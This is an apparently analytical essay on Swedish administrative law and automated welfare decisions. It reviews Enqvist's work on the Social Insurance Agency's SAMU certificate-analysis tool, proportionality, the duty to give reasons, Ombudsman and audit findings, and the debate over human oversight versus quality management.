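Everyday words such as "tired" are hard to translate into energy and capacity, as SAMU's project leader pointed out in Flamman.

A caseworker who read only the marked passages might conclude that the woman could manage a quiet desk job with one task at a time. The unmarked sentence about her back makes that job doubtful, and the one about unpredictable days makes most other jobs doubtful too. Both sentences were on the screen with the rest of the certificate, but SAMU had drawn attention to other passages.

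### Technical normativity and its three risks

Enqvist calls this effect technical normativity, a concept she takes from the legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt. It means that a system's design influences which factors people consider and how much weight they give them. People cannot give an answer that a form has no option for. SAMU doesn't force anyone to reach a particular assessment, but it can make some assessments more likely. This becomes a legal problem if SAMU steers assessments away from the conditions for the benefit, and Enqvist sees three ways this could happen.

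SAMU could lead caseworkers to give the DFA chain too much weight. The agency developed the chain as a working method, and it does not follow directly from the statute. In HFD 2022 ref. 47, the Supreme Administrative Court held that a complete and logical chain is not a legal requirement for compensation. The case concerned sickness benefit, but Enqvist explains that it also matters for the two benefits where caseworkers use SAMU, which the agency had introduced the year before. SAMU reinforces the chain by arranging its findings under "Functions" and "Activities", even in psychiatric cases, where the National Audit Office and the public representative for social insurance have found the chain less than ideal.

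Enqvist warns against exaggerating the difference between SAMU and older forms of steering. The agency used the chain long before SAMU, and its internal guidelines and medical decision support had sometimes already drawn caseworkers away from the legal conditions. The chain would remain if the agency withdrew SAMU, but the tool adds a visible reminder of it in each case it analyses.

Another risk is that SAMU has blind spots, several of which result from deliberate choices. It cannot detect impairments that it has no model for. It also analyses the certificate only in medical terms, while the legal test is what the person can do in paid work on the labour market, a standard that has no connection to the ICF. Other gaps depend on how the doctor writes, because SAMU is more likely to miss expressions that were rare in the training material. Enqvist warns that this could reinforce existing biases.

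The agency's main argument for the tool is uniformity. Caseworkers without medical training may interpret the same certificate differently or overlook different parts of it, so whether a claimant receives compensation could depend on who handles the case. SAMU gives them all the same prompts. This is a serious argument, especially when a doctor mixes medical terms with everyday language. But a shared tool can also spread mistakes. Without it, one caseworker might miss the sentence about the woman's back while another noticed it. If everyone relied on SAMU's selection, they would all miss it and make the same wrong decision.

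The remaining risk is that assessing the parts displaces the overall assessment. SAMU divides a certificate into short passages and matches each to a category. Enqvist explains why this cannot replace a caseworker's judgement by distinguishing a case-specific assessment from an individual one. A case-specific assessment is produced by a person or system for the case at hand. An individual assessment also involves putting the facts in context and judging whether this person meets the conditions for the benefit. SAMU's output is case-specific because it comes from the claimant's own certificate, but it is not an individual assessment. In the invented example, SAMU could correctly mark every sentence it had a model for without assessing what the whole certificate meant for the woman's ability to work.

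The distinction is useful because authorities can easily present the first kind of assessment as the second. SAMU's outcomes may still be good. Enqvist accepts that its analysis will often agree with an individual assessment. A caseworker who would otherwise have skimmed a long certificate may also find something important because SAMU marked it.

Caseworkers remain responsible for the decision and may ignore SAMU's analysis entirely. The agency tells them that the tool does not cover every relevant code and that its answers are only probabilities. Enqvist takes this as a sign that the agency understands the tool's limits, but she worries that caseworkers under time pressure will read mainly or only the marked passages. Försäkringskassan itself warns that people tend to follow a system's output uncritically, and that the risk grows as the system becomes less transparent.

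Enqvist describes the three problems as risks, not established effects. Testing for them would require comparing decisions made with and without the tool, or recording which parts of the certificates caseworkers read. Försäkringskassan said in 2025 that the effects of its AI tools had been difficult to estimate, partly because its working methods changed along with the technology.

The certificates may soon become more uniform. According to Försäkringskassan, a national working group began in autumn 2024 to structure and standardise the information in certificates that health services share with state agencies. More consistent certificates would give SAMU fewer wordings to recognise and could spare caseworkers some guesswork. But if preset choices replaced free descriptions, doctors would face the same difficulty as the mother with two jobs, and might be unable to tell the caseworker that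 a patient "has good and bad days and cannot predict them".

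## Discretion, proportionality and responsibility for automated decisions

A caseworker who uses SAMU still makes the decision, but other people have chosen in advance which impairments the tool can find. When software decides a case alone, no official considers the claimant. Enqvist and her co-authors examine how automation affects an official's judgement and who is responsible for the outcome.

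### Discretion and vague rules

An official has discretion when the law allows more than one outcome and lets the official choose. If an authority "may" waive all or part of a debt, two officials could treat the same debtor differently and both act lawfully. A vague condition does not give officials discretion. Caseworkers may disagree about whether illness has lastingly reduced someone's work capacity by a quarter, but in principle at most one answer is right, and a court can correct the others.

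An authority that programs the waiver rule decides in advance how it will use its freedom, even for debtors whose circumstances nobody foresaw. If it programs the work-capacity rule, it commits itself to one interpretation and repeats any mistake in every case. Either way, the people who specify the software make choices that caseworkers used to make. McCann (2023), in *Discretion in the Automated Administrative State*, denies that the algorithm itself is a site of discretion. McCann sees the threat as being that automation changes the relationships between the traditional decision-makers and can restrict the discretion of those who are supposed to have it.

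Since May 2023, Finland's general legislation has allowed authorities to automate a decision only to the extent that the matter requires no individual consideration, according to *Automated decision-making*, a page by the Finnish pension insurer Varma. Section 28 of the Swedish Act has no such condition, so the limits must come from other law.

### The argument from proportionality

Proportionality could set some of those limits. A measure that restricts someone's rights is proportionate if it pursues a legitimate aim, can help to achieve it, goes no further than necessary and does not burden the person more than the aim justifies. An agency that demanded a parent's full medical history to verify one day at home with a sick child would fail this test, because a less intrusive check would be enough.

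In *Discretion, automation, and proportionality*, Enqvist and Naarttijärvi (2023) start from the fact that constitutional and human rights law, administrative law, and data protection law all impose the principle of proportionality on authorities. They find that it applies at four stages, which they call legislative, system, decision and ex post proportionality. Each stage has different implications for discretion and for how far an authority can automate. To satisfy the principle, the people overseeing a system must be aware of the context and have control over whether the output is proportionate. Enqvist and Naarttijärvi conclude that proportionality is another reason to keep people in charge of automated systems, and that this role may be "significantly more demanding" than current legal discussions of "humans in the loop" imply.

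The table applies the four stages to two familiar benefits. The examples are illustrations and do not come from the chapter.

| Stage | Fixed child allowance | Work-capacity assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Legislative | Parliament has set the amount and the age limit | Parliament has set a threshold and left the assessment to the agency |
| System | The software needs a few register entries | The software would need health data and some way of weighing them |
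| Decision | Almost nothing remains to weigh | Someone must decide how much more evidence to demand and what it proves |
| Ex post | Correct a wrong entry and pay what is due | Reconsider the evidence, including anything a tool missed |

The argument has little relevance to child allowance at the decision stage, because proportionality does not permit an official to pay a family more than the statutory amount, however great its need. A human reviewer would mainly have to catch factual errors, such as a wrong birth year. Enqvist and Naarttijärvi generally consider such limited oversight insufficient.

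The work-capacity assessment requires an understanding of context, mostly because of the condition for the benefit rather than because of proportionality. Proportionality is also relevant when the agency decides how much to ask of a sick claimant. It probably matters most when an authority imposes a burden and has several lawful ways of doing so, for instance when it reclaims money or chooses a sanction. A rule that is reasonable for most debtors may ruin a few of them, so someone has to be able to notice those cases.

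One could accept all this and still doubt that the decision-maker must be human. Covilla, in *Artificial Intelligence and Administrative Discretion*, notes that the rules in the EU, the US and Spain do not prohibit AI in discretionary decisions, and argues that authorities can use it where the discretion involves correlations. Covilla would adapt the duty of care, the duty to give reasons and judicial review to this use, according to how a decision affects the person. The disagreement with Enqvist and Naarttijärvi is narrower than it seems, because a correlation might help an official predict which debtors will repay but does not settle how much hardship the state may cause in order to collect.

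### Why software mostly says yes

The duty to give reasons already restrains automation in Sweden. Section 32 of the Administrative Procedures Act requires reasons for every decision that affects someone in a not insignificant way, unless reasons are "obviously unnecessary". According to the preparatory works, this is usually the case when an authority grants exactly what a person applied for based on that person's own information. In her chapter for the Nordic Council of Ministers, Enqvist suggests that this exception helps explain why most automated decisions in Sweden are favourable, since software that only approves applications does not have to write individual explanations.

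Enqvist sees a trend towards automating unfavourable decisions too, which makes the duty to give reasons more important. She and Naarttijärvi considered it hard for automated systems to produce clear, individual reasons in complex cases. Language models have since made it easy to generate text that looks individual, but it is harder to ensure that the stated reasons are the ones that determined the outcome.

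The Swedish Migration Agency failed this test with a much simpler system. People whose cases have dragged on can ask a Swedish authority to decide them, and the agency used software to answer these requests. The software rejected every request with a standard answer instead of an individual assessment, stating that the agency had not yet had time to decide the case but not why. The Parliamentary Ombudsman, who supervises authorities on Parliament's behalf, found that the outcome was predetermined and that the procedure in practice circumvented the legal remedy for delay. The agency then changed part of its procedure.

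### Independent agencies and neutral laws

The agency that runs such a system is mainly responsible for it, for constitutional reasons. Neither the Government nor any other authority may determine how an agency decides a particular case involving the exercise of power over an individual. Swedish ministers therefore cannot intervene in these cases, unlike ministers in many other countries. If the Government thinks an agency is misapplying the law, its remedy is to seek a change in the law. About 340 authorities report to the Government under these terms, and 290 municipalities have their own constitutional right to self-government.

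Each authority has therefore developed much of its technology by itself. The Government can steer this work through budgets and assignments, and in 2018 it set up an Agency for Digital Government to coordinate it. But much cooperation remains voluntary. In eSam, for example, 35 state authorities and the association of municipalities and regions agree on common legal guidelines. The guidelines are not binding, but Enqvist finds that they strongly influence how agencies interpret the law.

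The agencies have a lot to interpret, partly because Swedish legislators prefer technology-neutral rules, which state what an authority must achieve but not by what technical means. Such rules do not become obsolete with each new system, but they can give little guidance on what a general duty requires of a program. The constitution also leaves gaps. It prohibits authorities from handing the exercise of public power to private parties without statutory support, but a government committee found it unclear when hiring a company to develop a decision system would breach this rule.

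Enqvist does not blame the decentralised model for every problem, and she cites the Agency for Digital Government's view that its flexibility may suit rapid technical change well. Agencies' independence also protects claimants from political pressure in individual cases. But a single design choice can settle thousands of cases at once, and an agency may make that choice without Parliament or the courts ever considering it.

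### Who corrects the system

Swedish administrative courts normally examine whether an individual decision is correct. If software caused a mistake, the court changes that decision or sends it back to the authority, but it does not review the software. The Ombudsman can examine the whole procedure. According to Enqvist, it has so far given more guidance on digital administration than any other body.

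Several of these cases concerned benefits. The Social Insurance Agency was slow to correct errors from its automated processing of the income on which sickness benefit is based. As a result, one person withdrew an appeal and lost rights. The Public Employment Service repeatedly warned jobseekers of sanctions, or suspended their right to compensation, without reason. The Ombudsman held the authorities responsible for having safeguards to correct errors caused by automation, but did not question whether they were allowed to automate.

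This form of control is limited because the Ombudsman chooses which complaints to investigate and cannot change a benefit decision. The Ombudsman's criticism is also not binding, although authorities usually take it seriously.

Outsiders who want to examine the software depend on the constitutional right of access to official documents. In 2020 an administrative court of appeal treated the source code behind Trelleborg municipality's automated income support decisions as an official document. The municipality owned the program, so the court saw no harm to the supplier in releasing it. In 2019 another administrative court of appeal had refused access to the software for dental care subsidies because it could reveal how to get around the controls. Enqvist also doubts that source code explains much to people who cannot read it.

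### What the auditors found

The most extensive Swedish evidence on this subject comes from the Swedish National Audit Office's *Automated decision-making in public administration* (2020). The auditors surveyed 13 agencies and examined three areas closely: parental benefit, income tax for private individuals and learner's permits for drivers. In 2019, the 13 agencies made 148 million decisions about people and companies, 121 million of them by software without human involvement.

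Automation gave people faster decisions. Administrative costs fell in all three areas, though the auditors could attribute the saving to automation only for parental benefit. Automation also made treatment more uniform, because every case went through the same automatic checks and the same criteria determined which cases an official should examine.

The agencies knew much less about whether the decisions were correct. They tested their IT systems methodically, but their manual checks of cases with a high risk of fraud or error were inadequate, and they did only limited follow-up of fully automated decisions. Some automated decisions lacked clear and readable documentation. The auditors also found shortcomings in how the agencies divided responsibility for the automated processes.

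Enqvist rightly uses the audit to support her call for closer supervision, but it does not show that many decisions were wrong or disproportionate, because the agencies had not collected the information needed to tell.

The auditors recommended that the Social Insurance Agency continue introducing checks based on risk profiles in parental benefit. Five years later the agency stopped using its machine-learning risk profile for temporary parental benefit. A check that protects public money can itself intrude on claimants or single out some groups, so it needs its own proportionality assessment. The Equality Ombudsman's 2022 survey of 34 authorities, which Enqvist also discusses, suggests that such assessments were often incomplete. Fourteen of the authorities made automated decisions about large numbers of people, and their risk analyses rarely considered the legal grounds of discrimination.

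### Can a person in the loop do the job?

In *Approaching the Human in the Loop*, Enarsson, Enqvist and Naarttijärvi discuss hybrid decisions, to which both software and people contribute. They cover policing, social welfare and online content moderation, the three contexts of the HYDE project. In each, the usual reason for involving a person is that people are more sensitive to context and may catch errors or injustices that a system would miss. But the person's legal task differs. A police officer who acts on an automated alert may interfere with someone's liberty, while a moderator often applies a private company's rules and has to consider freedom of expression.

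In welfare, the caseworker has to investigate the claim and apply the conditions for the benefit. A person who only confirms that the software ran correctly has done neither. For the mother with two part-time jobs, useful oversight would mean asking about the job that the form left out. This takes time, access to the original information and the authority to depart from the system's result. The three authors argue that the legal principles need to be analysed separately in each context, and that researchers should also study empirically how people and systems work together.

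Swedish administrative law does not explicitly require human oversight of automated decisions, and Enqvist wants the Government to investigate whether it should. In her 2023 article on the AI Act, she examines who should oversee what, and when. She finds that the Act mainly requires high-risk systems to make oversight possible and does not oblige authorities to carry it out at set intervals or on particular occasions. The Act would also create what she calls a threshold effect, because a complicated rule-based system can treat people just as rigidly as an AI system but falls outside these requirements.

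Other scholars doubt that more oversight would help much. Koulu (2020), in *Proceduralizing control and discretion*, warns that it could become "an empty procedural shell" that justifies algorithms without protecting anyone's rights. An experiment also gives some reason for doubt. Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, gave 292 people online a prediction task and let them choose between recommendations from an algorithm and from another participant. Some handed over the prediction completely, while others used an arrangement that kept a human in the loop. Participants chose the algorithm more often when a human stayed involved, but the resulting decisions were less accurate.

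The participants were not legally trained caseworkers, and predictions have correct answers in a sense that judgments about the fairness of a sanction do not. Still, the result casts doubt on the assumption that adding a person makes a system safer. The EDPS's *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025), a paper by the EU institutions' data protection supervisor, treats oversight as dependent on conditions. It calls for explainable decisions, a clear interface, and operators with training, expertise and suitable intentions. *How context matters* (2025), a study in the *Journal of European Social Policy*, examines the frontline staff who oversee automated welfare systems, because earlier research had concentrated on people's cognitive limitations. Its focus is close to Enqvist's concern about caseworkers under time pressure, who may be well aware that SAMU can miss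 things.

### Quality management and oversight by design

Hirvonen and Westerling propose a different remedy in *Beyond Human Oversight*. They compare Article 14 of the proposed AI Act, on human oversight, with Article 17, on quality management, which covers the procedures an organisation uses to keep its systems working properly. They argue that, for public administration, legislators should concentrate on making quality management mandatory instead of "creating false promises" about human oversight.

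The Swedish figures make their proposal more persuasive. An agency cannot review 121 million decisions a year individually, but it can test its code, check samples and record who is responsible for each process. This would address most of the weaknesses the auditors found, but it might not help unusual claimants. A system can pass every test and still produce a disproportionate result for someone whose circumstances its designers never considered, and sampling will probably miss that person.

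Enqvist agrees with much of this approach. She wants authorities to assess risks with legal and technical experts before they introduce a system, and she warns against letting these assessments become a formality. But she still sees human oversight as a possible legal requirement. She wants the proposed inquiry to consider whether caseworkers or technicians should carry it out, and whether they should examine the technology or its results. Checks of the technology could overlap considerably with quality management.

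Her recent work with Motzfeldt takes up the same problem. *Towards 'Oversight by Design'?*, a December 2025 editorial by Enqvist, Motzfeldt and Suksi, introduced an issue of the *European Review of Digital Administration and Law* on the legal foundations for effective oversight in automated public administration. An article by Enqvist and Motzfeldt follows it. "By design" normally means that developers build a safeguard into a system from the start. A benefit system could, for example, log which rule determined each outcome, or stop cases that the rules do not fit, as the Social Insurance Agency's software already stops cases with missing information.
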